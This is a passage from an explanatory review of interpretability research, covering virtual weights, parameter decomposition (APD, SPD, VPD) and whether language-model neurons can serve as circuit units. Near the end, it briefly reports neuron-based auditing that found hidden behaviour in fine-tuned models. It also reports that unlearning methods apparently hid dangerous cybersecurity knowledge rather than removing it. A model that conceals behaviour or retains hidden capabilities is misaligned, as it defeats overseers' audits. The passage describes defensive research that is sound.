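| Inputs to latents | 21 million |
| Latents to logits | 17 million |
| Inputs to logits through the four attention heads | 84 million |
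| Inputs to latents through the four attention heads | 84 million |
| Pairs of inputs that determine where the heads attend | 105 million |

The total is about 331 million, more than 100 times the original number of parameters, because every pair of endpoints now has its own weight instead of sharing the stream.

Turner and colleagues measured each weight in two ways. Effectiveness is the size of its effect on the model's predictions. If a is the vector of the weight's contributions to the logits and p is the vector of output probabilities, then

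effectiveness = ½ E[Var_p(a)] = ½ E[aᵀFa], with F = diag(p) − ppᵀ

F is the Fisher information matrix of the softmax, and E is an average over about 537 million tokens. The formula estimates the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, between the predictions with and without the weight. For a weight w from a source with activation s to a single logit j, it reduces to

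½ w² E[s² p_j(1 − p_j)]

A large weight therefore has little effect if it promotes a token that the rest of the model makes very unlikely. With s = 1, a weight of 3 to a token with probability one in a million has an effectiveness of 0.0000045, compared with 0.08 for a weight of 1 to a token with probability 0.2.

Helpfulness is the average rise in the loss when the weight is set to zero, so a negative value means that the weight does harm. For a weight to logit j, the change on one token is

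log(1 − p_j(1 − e^(−sw))) + sw (the second term only if j is the correct next token)

If the weight is positive, the first term is negative, because removing the weight frees probability for other tokens. The weight helps only if j is the correct token often enough for the second term to more than offset the first.

### From "IN" to "utions"

The training text includes some paper titles in capitals, and the model can complete ACETYLCHOLINE by predicting "E" after "IN". Yet the largest virtual weight from "IN" directly to the logits promotes "utions". This token never follows "IN" in the training data, so the second term in the formula is always zero and the weight can only do harm. Other paths push "utions" down, so this weight is only about a thousandth as effective as the most effective weights from "IN", which is probably why it remained after training. Sorting the weights from "IN" by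 effectiveness puts "T" first and "E" second.

The direct path from a token to a logit does not pass through the transcoder, so a bad dictionary cannot explain the misleading weight.

Large virtual weights can be helpful or misleading. A latent for Chinese text has its largest weights to the bytes that begin Chinese characters, and these weights are helpful. But a latent for the ends of French and other European words has its largest weights to tokens in Arabic script, and these weights are ineffective or harmful. Sorting the weights by effectiveness moves the Arabic tokens down the list, but some harmful weights remain among the helpful ones.

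In another case, the largest weights are misleading because they cancel out. One latent fires on line breaks in blocks of code, but its largest positive inputs come from positions in the text. The direct input from each position and the input through attention add up to a nearly constant amount, so position explains little about when the latent fires. The most effective inputs include other whitespace tokens, which have negative weights. Attention detects the surrounding code, and the negative weights stop the latent from firing on spaces within it.

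The most effective weights across the whole model were nearly all helpful. In a sample of 1,111 weights, the most effective helpful weight in each family was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. Moderately effective weights were a mix of helpful and harmful.

### Too many helpful weights

Turner and colleagues then removed the least effective weights and measured the rise in loss on new text. The full model's loss was 3.38 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. Removing 70% of the weights raised the loss by about 0.01 nats, and removing 85% raised it by less than 0.1. The loss rose much more when they chose which weights to remove by size.

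Removing 85% of the virtual weights still leaves about 50 million, while the transformer they replace has 2.9 million parameters. Removing 99% brought the number down to roughly that of the original transformer, but performance suffered badly.

A better ranking probably wouldn't help much. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% had positive average helpfulness, and tens of percent were still helpful when the team counted only statistically clear cases. That implies tens of millions of helpful weights in a one-layer model. But most help very little. The team estimates that 2.4% of the weights provide 90% of the total helpfulness and 13.6% provide 99%. These estimates add up the effects of removing weights one at a time, and removing many together may have a different effect.

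Even without the interference, too many helpful weights remain to form a short list of circuits, but their number depends on the chosen units. Suppose the model has learned that tokens in capitals follow one another, and the vocabulary has 500 such tokens. Written as connections between tokens, this one rule takes 250,000 helpful weights. With an intermediate feature for capitals, it takes 500 weights into the feature and 500 out of it. Turner and colleagues also suspect that the problem lies in their units, and suggest grouping tokens by language or part of speech.

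They also acknowledge that some of their transcoder's latents are polysemantic. The transformer's loss was still falling when training stopped, so longer training might have removed some of the harmful weights.

### Decomposing weights instead of activations

Parameter decomposition divides a network's weights into parts that add up to the original weights, in the hope that each part carries out one piece of the computation. Dictionary learning instead decomposes the network's activations.

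*Interpretability in Parameter Space* introduced the first version, Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD), in January 2025. APD uses gradients to estimate which parts matter most for an input, keeps the top k, and trains them to reproduce the network's output. It also penalises parts that span more layers or have a higher rank than necessary. APD recovered known mechanisms in toy models, but each part contained as many numbers as the whole network, so splitting 28 million weights into 10,000 parts would require 280 billion numbers. The results also depended heavily on k, and gradients can be poor estimates of what a part does.

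*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) replaced these large parts with rank-one matrices called subcomponents. A subcomponent u vᵀ reads its input along v and writes the result along u. For a matrix with 768 rows and 3,072 columns, each subcomponent takes 3,840 numbers to store instead of 2.4 million. There can be more subcomponents than the matrix has rows or columns, which allows for superposition. Instead of the fixed k, the method uses a small trained network to predict how important each subcomponent is for each input.

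This method, SPD, worked on harder toy models than APD could handle. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) extended it to small transformers and part of GPT-2. Goodfire's VPD, described in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026), then decomposed all of a language model except its embeddings.

### The VPD objective

VPD writes each weight matrix as

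W = Σ_c u_c v_cᵀ + Δ

where Δ is whatever the subcomponents miss. For each token, the trained network gives subcomponent c an importance g_c between 0 and 1. The subcomponent is then multiplied by a number m_c anywhere between g_c and 1. If g_c is 1, it has to stay as it is. If g_c is 0, it may stay, shrink or disappear, and the model's output should hardly change. The same applies to Δ, whose importance is always 0.

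Training minimises a weighted sum of five terms:

L = β₁L_adversarial + β₂L_random + β₃L_importance + β₄L_frequency + β₅L_Δ

L_random and L_adversarial measure how much the predictions differ from the original model's. The multipliers m_c are random in L_random, while in L_adversarial an optimiser chooses them to maximise this difference. L_importance penalises high importances, so that few subcomponents count as necessary for any token, and L_Δ keeps the remainder small.

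Without the first two terms, a decomposition could pass by having a separate part for every training example, each of which gives the right output when all the others are off. Such a lookup table would reveal nothing about the network. It fails if the output must stay correct when unneeded parts are switched back on, because those parts disturb the output. The same requirement means that parts that cancel each other both count as important. If one part adds 5 to a logit and another subtracts 5, removing both changes nothing, but removing only one changes the logit.

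L_frequency discourages a single subcomponent from doing two unrelated jobs. The penalty for each use of a subcomponent grows with how often it is needed in the batch, roughly in proportion to log₂(1 + number of uses). A subcomponent needed on 100 tokens for one job and another 100 for a second job incurs a penalty of 200 × log₂(201), or about 1,530. Splitting it into two subcomponents, one for each job, lowers the total to 2 × 100 × log₂(101), or about 1,330.

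In principle, explanations of single prompts that pass the strict test can also be combined into a global one. If one set of subcomponents is enough for the first prompt and another is enough for the second, the two sets together should work for both, since the extra subcomponents are harmless.

### What the decomposition found

Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed a four-layer model with 67 million parameters, 28 million of them outside the embeddings. They allowed 38,912 subcomponents, of which about 10,000 were ever important. On average, 205 were important per token. The number in use hardly changed when they allowed anywhere from half to four times as many subcomponents. By contrast, the latents of transcoders trained on the same model split as the dictionaries grew.

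In the attention layers, single subcomponents usually spanned several heads. One query subcomponent in layer 1 is important on 97% of tokens. It combines with a key subcomponent that is important on nearly all tokens to make several heads attend to recent tokens. Removing the query subcomponent sharply reduced this attention, while removing others had little effect. The same query subcomponent also combines with a second key subcomponent, for punctuation and line breaks, to make heads attend to earlier boundaries in the text. One head is involved in both behaviours. This is some evidence for attention superposition, though nobody has shown that the layer has more functions than heads.

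In "The princess lost her crown", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "lost", using a circuit that includes MLP subcomponents. On one route, subcomponents in the first MLP layer respond to "princess", and attention in the last layer carries the information that she is female to the position of "lost". On another, subcomponents in the third MLP layer respond to the verb and make a pronoun more likely. Removing the last attention subcomponent on the first route changed the top prediction to "his".

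These two routes involve only six subcomponents, which alone gave "her" a probability of 0.895, higher than the full model did. But when an adversary chose which other subcomponents to switch on, the probability fell below 0.0005. A more robust circuit needed 150 subcomponents, and the adversary still lowered the probability to 0.443. The six are enough to produce the answer, but they leave out much of what suppresses other answers. The team's LessWrong post on the work argues that this casts doubt on most methods of finding circuits, since they never test their circuits against an adversary.

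Goodfire's researchers also edited the model by hand. They found an MLP subcomponent that responds to the first character of emoticons such as ":)" and changed its write direction to promote the letter "o". The model then tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces. Fine-tuning a small add-on to the same matrix with 947 examples gave the same result with fewer side effects. The researchers also acknowledge picking an easy case. Still, the manual edit required no training and had the effect expected from the subcomponent's description.

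### Remaining weaknesses

The decomposition only roughly reproduces the original model when only the important subcomponents are active. Its loss is 2.72 with every subcomponent fully on, close to the original model's 2.71, but rises to 2.99 when the importances serve as the multipliers, a level the original model reached after only 9% of its training. VPD gave better predictions than transcoders with the same number of active units, but it no longer had a clear advantage when the team trained the methods on matching objectives.

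The model is also only partly robust to the adversary. The KL divergence from its original predictions was 0.83 after 20 steps of optimisation and 40 after 320 steps. This weakens the argument that explanations of single prompts can be combined. Complete robustness may be the wrong target, since an adversary can also exploit harmless interference between unused parts, but the team has not settled how much robustness is enough.

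It is unclear whether VPD will work on larger models. *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) applied it to one MLP matrix of Gemma 2 2B. A language model then had to pick out the one example in five that didn't belong to a subcomponent, and it succeeded 20% of the time, no better than guessing. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that VPD couldn't reproduce single matrices accurately enough to compare its circuits with those of other methods. Both teams were promoting alternatives to VPD, and both used it on one matrix at a time instead of a whole model.

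Their alternatives scale better but give up part of VPD's aim. Cao and colleagues tie each subcomponent to a latent that represents the model's activations, so that the two are active on the same tokens. This raised the score on Gemma to 62%, and they also applied the method to a matrix from the 8-billion-parameter Qwen 3. However, the method drops the requirement that unneeded parts be removable in any combination. Yan and colleagues factor each matrix into two sparse ones, and have done so for a matrix in a 27-billion-parameter model. They get circuits that need fewer connections, but caution against assuming that each unit has a single meaning.

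Some computations may not divide into a sum of parts. Olah and colleagues imagine a network that has to double two features pointing in opposite directions along one dimension. A single weight of 2 doubles both. If each feature had its own component with a weight of 2, the weights would add up to 4. One can treat the shared weight as a single component here, but this becomes less natural when features overlap only partly.

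VPD also leaves the MLP layer's nonlinearity in place, so one subcomponent's effect on a neuron still depends on the other subcomponents. The team therefore drew its circuits using gradients, so each circuit again describes only one prompt. Preliminary measurements suggest that the interactions inside neurons are simpler than they could be. But the connections between layers still run through the residual stream, so Turner and colleagues expect similar interference in the virtual weights between subcomponents, even if researchers learn to describe the interactions inside neurons.

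## Whether neurons can serve as the units

Latents and subcomponents come from an extra training process, so circuits built from them inherit its errors. Neurons are part of the model itself and need no such training. If researchers could interpret neurons, they could trace circuits through MLP layers without a substitute model. Some groups have tried to train models whose neurons are easier to interpret. Others now argue that the neurons of ordinary language models are already interpretable.

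### Making neurons compete

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, gave the MLP layer an activation function that makes its neurons compete:

SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x)

The function multiplies each neuron's input by a weight. The weights across the layer add up to 1, and a neuron with a much larger input than the others gets a large share of that total.

Suppose a layer has 100 neurons. One feature gives a single neuron an input of 4, and another gives four neurons an input of 2 each. All other inputs are zero, so the two input vectors have the same length. The first feature produces an output of 1.42 on its neuron, but the second produces only 0.12 on each of its four, so its output vector is about one-sixth as long. Training therefore favours features that line up with single neurons.

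On its own, this change generally made SoLU models perform like ordinary models 30 to 50% smaller, and the loss was greater in larger models. Adding a normalisation step after the activation function fixed this. In blind tests, a significantly larger share of neurons in SoLU models than in ordinary models seemed to match a concept that people could name.

Part of this gain was illusory. Normalisation rescales the layer's output to a standard size, so both features in the example have output vectors of length 10. The model can still spread a feature over several neurons and use it whenever no single-neuron feature is active to dominate the output. Anyone who examines neurons through their strongest activations will miss such features. Anthropic warned that SoLU may make some features easier to interpret by hiding others and making those even harder to interpret.

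### Removing most of the weights

In November 2025, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI restricted the connections instead. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they trained small transformers on Python code. After each update, they kept only the largest entries of every weight matrix and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was non-zero.

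A neuron in such a model can read from and write to only a few coordinates of the residual stream, so spreading a concept over many coordinates uses up scarce connections. The restriction also gives the stream a privileged basis, unlike in ordinary transformers, because rotating the stream would make the sparse matrices dense. Individual coordinates of the stream can therefore have meanings too.

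The team wrote 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that performed well with every other unit fixed at its average value. These circuits had about 16 times fewer connections than those in an ordinary model with the same overall prediction error. Removing only a circuit's units severely harmed performance on its task.

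The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 connections. The first MLP layer produces two signals. One is positive at any opening quotation mark, and the other is positive at a double mark and negative at a single one. In a later layer, an attention head uses the first signal as a key to find the opening mark and the second as a value to copy the type of mark to the current position. The copied type determines how the model closes the string.

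Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. An attention head averages a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far, and a second head promotes two closing brackets if the average is high enough. Two opening brackets give an average of 0.2 over 10 tokens but only 0.02 over 100. The model should therefore fail on long nested lists, and it did. A stray opening bracket in an earlier comment also made it close a flat list twice. Correct predictions of mistakes like these are stronger evidence for an explanation than a plausible description of what each unit does.

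The researchers studied only three circuits by hand, all for tasks that looked simple, and spent about a day on each. A circuit's units often had many connections that the task didn't use. The main components of the string circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, of which the circuit uses 9. The six channels in the bracket circuit have 283 connections, and minor components that the team left out of its account add 1,217. The team thought it could probably have understood the string circuit without knowing the task, but not the bracket circuit.

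Weight sparsity reduces capability much more than SoLU does. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary models of similar ability, and the team doubts that they will ever match the best models. With the number of non-zero weights held constant, wider models were more capable and easier to interpret, but nobody has kept sparse models interpretable beyond some tens of millions of non-zero weights. Some concepts were still spread over several nodes that also served other functions.

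The team therefore tried to use a sparse model to explain an ordinary one. They trained the two side by side, with maps called bridges that translate the activations of one into those of the other before each attention and MLP layer. When they changed the sparse model's signal for quotation mark type and translated the change across the bridges, the ordinary model became much more likely to write a single quote. A similar edit for a different task had a weaker effect. Both tests used four-layer models, so they show only that such translation is possible on a small scale.

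### Circuits made of ordinary neurons

In 2023, a team at OpenAI had GPT-4 describe GPT-2's neurons and scored the descriptions with the same kind of test that Cunningham and colleagues used for latents. Cammarata, who started the project, recalled in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that only about 1.7% of neurons counted as interpretable, even by the most generous measure. Early circuit comparisons, including the one by Marks and colleagues on subject-verb agreement, also favoured dictionaries over neurons.

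Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, argue that such comparisons were unfair to neurons because they used the coordinates of an MLP layer's output as the baseline. These coordinates come after the multiplication by W_out, so they have no privileged basis. In Llama 3.1 8B, circuits made of actual neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of output coordinates. The team then closed the remaining gap with a better way to measure each neuron's contribution.

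This requires a closer look at neurons in recent models. Each one takes two readings of the residual stream, a gate g and a second value u, and computes

h = g · σ(g) · u

where σ is a smooth switch that rises from 0 to 1. The neuron is nearly off when g is far below zero. When g is positive, h has the same sign as u, so the neuron either adds its output vector to the stream or subtracts it. Researchers call the positive and negative activations of a neuron its two poles.

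To assign credit, Arora and colleagues hold σ(g), the attention patterns and the normalisation factors fixed at their values for the prompt. h is then the product of g·σ(g) and u. Suppose g·σ(g) is 2 and u is 3, so h is 6. Multiplying each reading by its gradient credits 6 to the gate and 6 to u, a total of 12. Their method, RelP, halves both credits so that they add up to 6. It needs one backward pass through the model, whereas the previous method used ten and was less accurate.

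With RelP, about 200 neurons were enough to reproduce almost all of the model's preference for the correct verb form, and without them almost none of it remained. Circuits made of SAE latents were no smaller for the same accuracy. But when the team started from 1,000 neurons and removed connections, about 100,000 connections had to remain to preserve just over 80% of the effect. A diagram with that many connections would be unreadable even if each neuron had a clear label.

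The team also repeated the Dallas experiment on the chat version of the same Llama model. The method found 257 neurons that contributed to the answer "Austin", and the researchers picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. These formed the same kinds of groups that Lindsey and colleagues had found in Claude with transcoders, including groups for Dallas, Texas and naming a capital. Changing the strength of each group changed the model's top answer in all but one case, and suppressing the Texas group made the model answer with the capitals of other states.

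The resemblance between the two diagrams is weaker evidence than the interventions, because the researchers already knew which groups to look for. The most convincing intervention changes a single neuron that responds to "is" in questions about state capitals. Turning this neuron up or down could switch the top answer from the capital to the state for most of the 50 questions tested. The neuron therefore has a consistent effect that its description predicts, and the researchers found it without a dictionary.

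### Rereading the car and the dogs

Cammarata, now at Goodfire, argues more broadly that researchers were wrong to accept superposition as the explanation of polysemantic neurons. He starts with evidence he helped produce.

*Zoom In*, a 2020 paper by Cammarata, Chris Olah and others, described a circuit in InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014. In this circuit, a unit that detected cars passed its signal to several neurons that seemed to detect dogs. The researchers concluded that the network was storing the car signal in the dog neurons so that later neurons could recover it. They published no other circuit of this kind, and Cammarata never saw another. He now says that no later neuron recovers the car signal from the dog neurons. This is a serious problem for the old interpretation, since storing the signal would then be useless.

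According to *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, a Chinese news report on the essay (高, 2026), the supposed dog neurons detect symmetrical objects that face the camera, which helps to recognise both cars and dogs. They had looked like dog detectors because researchers judged them by artificial images that an optimiser had adjusted to activate each neuron as strongly as possible. The training data contained far more dogs than cars, and the optimiser tended to get stuck on images of dogs.

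The same report describes a new account of an even better-known neuron, which responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata's team found that it responds to V-shapes, including flames and jets of water from a fireboat, and that round shapes have the opposite effect. This description covers the flames and water jets, which the old one did not.

Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with later architectural improvements but the same size and training data. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99 to 100% were in the new version. He then trained versions that differed in size by a factor of up to 300. Neurons in the small versions covered broader categories, with one neuron for many kinds of car where a larger version had several. If a shortage of neurons caused unrelated features to share them, the small versions should instead have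 been the hardest to interpret.

This is good evidence that an image classifier can have too few neurons without forming arbitrary mixtures. But a classifier can merge kinds of car and lose only some precision. A language model may need to keep thousands of specific names apart, and merging those would do more harm. The experiment also doesn't make the original network readable, since Cammarata says its old architecture still produces messy deep layers when he retrains it.

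### Recursive generalization

Cammarata's alternative explanation for neurons with several meanings is "recursive generalization", in which a neuron gradually extends from detecting one thing to detecting related things. One neuron in a language model first detected "iy", and during training it came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last of these would think them unrelated.

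One can test this claim by watching neurons gain meanings during training. If networks group features only because they rarely occur together, a neuron's new meanings should have no particular connection with its existing ones. If Cammarata is right, each new meaning should be close to one the neuron already has. He reports seeing the pattern he predicts in every case where he has watched neurons develop, including the least legible neurons he could find in retrained versions of the original InceptionV1.

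Even if a chain of associations links everything a neuron responds to, the neuron may not be readable. One example is a neuron that starts with yellow rapeseed flowers and extends to other yellow things, round objects, dogs in fields of flowers and finally broccoli. Each step makes sense, but someone who sees the neuron fire still can't tell whether the image contains a flower, a dog or broccoli. Such chains can connect almost any two things, so a count of neurons with "unrelated" meanings depends heavily on how long a chain the counter allows.

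Cammarata estimates from preliminary checks of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and he does not yet understand the remaining 2 to 4%. He reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters. These estimates count a neuron's positive and negative poles separately, so a neuron with a different job at each pole counts as two single-job units. Counting this way is reasonable for tracing circuits, because the sign shows which job the neuron is doing, but the share of whole neurons with a single job is presumably lower.

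Cammarata warns against treating the percentages as precise. They depend on how different two things must be to count as separate jobs and on how weak an activation the researcher considers. For example, a neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. An automatic tool listed other, seemingly unrelated jobs for this neuron, but in many of those cases the next word was "boat". The tool did not detect the connection because it used only the preceding text.

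Bricken and colleagues included weak activations in their 2023 ratings, which were far less favourable to neurons than the newer estimates. The newer estimates are much more persuasive if weak activations turn out to have little effect on the model.

### Tests on a recent language model

In November, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, including Cammarata, tested whether neurons can serve as the units of circuit analysis, along with two related claims (*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, 2026). They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Its MLP layers are divided into many small networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them.

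First, they set the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the chosen experts to zero on every forward pass. The model's loss rose by 2.9%, so most of the experts' effect comes from their strongest activations. But the rise is not negligible, because in the earlier scaling example for dictionaries, where a model has a loss of 2.0, it would bring the loss to that of a model trained with about 31% of the compute.

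For each neuron, they then traced which earlier units caused its strong activations and which later ones used its output, and grouped activations with similar connections into "modes". Most neurons had only one mode, or one that accounted for nearly all of their causal effect. One neuron's main mode, for example, relates to Colorado, and a rare second mode relates to tornadoes. This analysis tests whether the model uses a neuron's inputs in the same way, which is more relevant to circuits than whether those inputs have similar meanings.

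In the third test, AI agents ran experiments on neurons and wrote a short description of each. Another model used the descriptions to judge whether a neuron would fire on a passage, and was right 95% of the time when the alternatives were random text. When the team replaced a neuron's strong activations with ones predicted from its description, this undid 73% of the damage caused by removing the neuron, where 100% is the most that such a replacement could undo. The agents could also write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in 10 billion tokens of ordinary text.

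The 73% is more informative than the 95% because a random passage is unlikely to mention Colorado, so even a rough description can distinguish it from one that activates the neuron. A description that listed three unrelated subjects could also do well. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that some neurons are polysemantic, and conclude only that a short description can usually cover the few things a neuron does.

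### Unrelated inputs, related outputs

Shone and Dunlap at Anthropic looked at both what activates neurons and what neurons write to the residual stream. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B contributes "John" to the output both when the prompt is about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and when it is about who wrote the fourth Gospel. The neuron looks polysemantic if judged by its inputs, but it does the same thing to the output in both cases. An automatic description of the text that activates the neuron doesn't mention "John", so some neurons may have seemed confusing only because researchers described their inputs instead of their outputs.

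The 1% figure counts only cases in which a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at the same moment. It leaves out a neuron that adds one concept in one text and an unrelated one in another. A clear output also does not explain why the neuron fires. To predict when the model will say "John", one still needs to know about both the password cracker and the Gospel.

Such neurons may be useful in practice even if they are not fully understood. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) chose neurons by their descriptions, the text that activated them and their outputs, without using labelled examples. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity searches, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering a model with the neurons' output vectors worked about as well as trained methods.

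Neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviour in fine-tuned models. Since a fine-tuned model keeps the original's neurons, the researchers could compare each neuron before and after training, and built auditing methods that work from the weights. They made the same comparison on models that other researchers had trained to forget dangerous knowledge about cybersecurity. Most of the training methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge rather than remove it.

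### How many neurons a model needs

Goodfire's sparsity result came from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 28 November 2026) covers 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. inneratom-ai measured how many neurons each model had to keep on each token, with the permitted rise in loss fixed at the same 2.9%. Seventeen of the models were dense, meaning every token goes through the whole of each MLP layer.

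| Family of dense models | Sizes, in parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

In all four families, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, so the number needed per token still rose about twentyfold. The number matters more than the share because a researcher has to understand individual neurons.

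The study also gives higher figures for Goodfire's own model. Tigges and colleagues had left one expert untouched because it processes every token. If that expert is counted, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons instead of 7.8%. When all the neurons are ranked together rather than layer by layer, 12% are enough for the same loss.

Neurons in mixture-of-experts models may also look cleaner than they are. A neuron in an expert receives only the tokens that the router sends there, so it may seem selective because the router has already sorted the text. In two such models, inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with an ordinary clustering algorithm instead, and the neurons looked almost as selective. inneratom-ai has not yet repeated this check on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on which token it is.

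The 286,000 neurons per token don't contradict the circuits of about 200, because the larger number is needed to preserve all of the model's predictions. A circuit for subject-verb agreement only has to account for the difference between two verb forms, with everything else held at its average. Single behaviours may therefore be traceable through neurons, but a full account of what the model does on even one token would be far too long to read. The dictionary that Ameisen and colleagues trained for Claude 3.5 Haiku used only about 235 latents per token, but it left substantial errors that using neurons avoids.

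Labelling the units is also only part of explaining a complex behaviour. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete neuron circuit is still too large for a person to interpret easily, and that researchers need better ways to group neurons. Gao and colleagues raise the more pessimistic possibility that capable models do some complex tasks in ways that no simple description can capture. In that case, a model could be hard to understand even if every neuron were easy to interpret.

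Another critic, testingthewaters (2026), points out in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that the results depend on which texts researchers use. One purpose of interpretability is to predict unexpected behaviour, so descriptions should also work on unusual inputs, such as gibberish, attempts to bypass a model's safeguards, or patterns the model has to learn from the prompt. They should also tell us more than we could learn by reading the prompt. The single neuron for state capitals meets this last requirement on a small scale, since changing it changes the answer in a way the prompt alone would not reveal.

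### What remains in the residual stream

Even if every neuron had a single meaning, the residual stream would still need superposition. In Llama 3.1 8B, about 459,000 neurons write to a stream with 4,096 dimensions. Linsefors expects compression in the stream but not in the neurons.

The results on neurons don't show that dictionaries for the residual stream were a mistake. The stream has no neurons, so researchers still have to find directions or subspaces to learn what the model represents at a given point in it. Attention heads also read from the stream, so interpretable MLP neurons don't explain why a head attends to one token rather than another.

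Overlap in the stream also affects the connections between neurons. The virtual weight from one neuron's output to a later neuron's gate can be large merely because their vectors overlap, as with the interference weights between latents. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers, which should help researchers interpret these connections but doesn't show which ones the model needs. RelP avoids the problem by measuring contributions on particular prompts, so its circuits, like attribution graphs, may not apply to other text.

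Goodfire's chief technology officer, Dan Balsam, expects different parts of a model to need different tools. In *Thinking in Silico*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, he suggested parameter decomposition for attention and a subspace-finding method for the residual stream. He considers MLP layers fairly sparse and tractable as they are.
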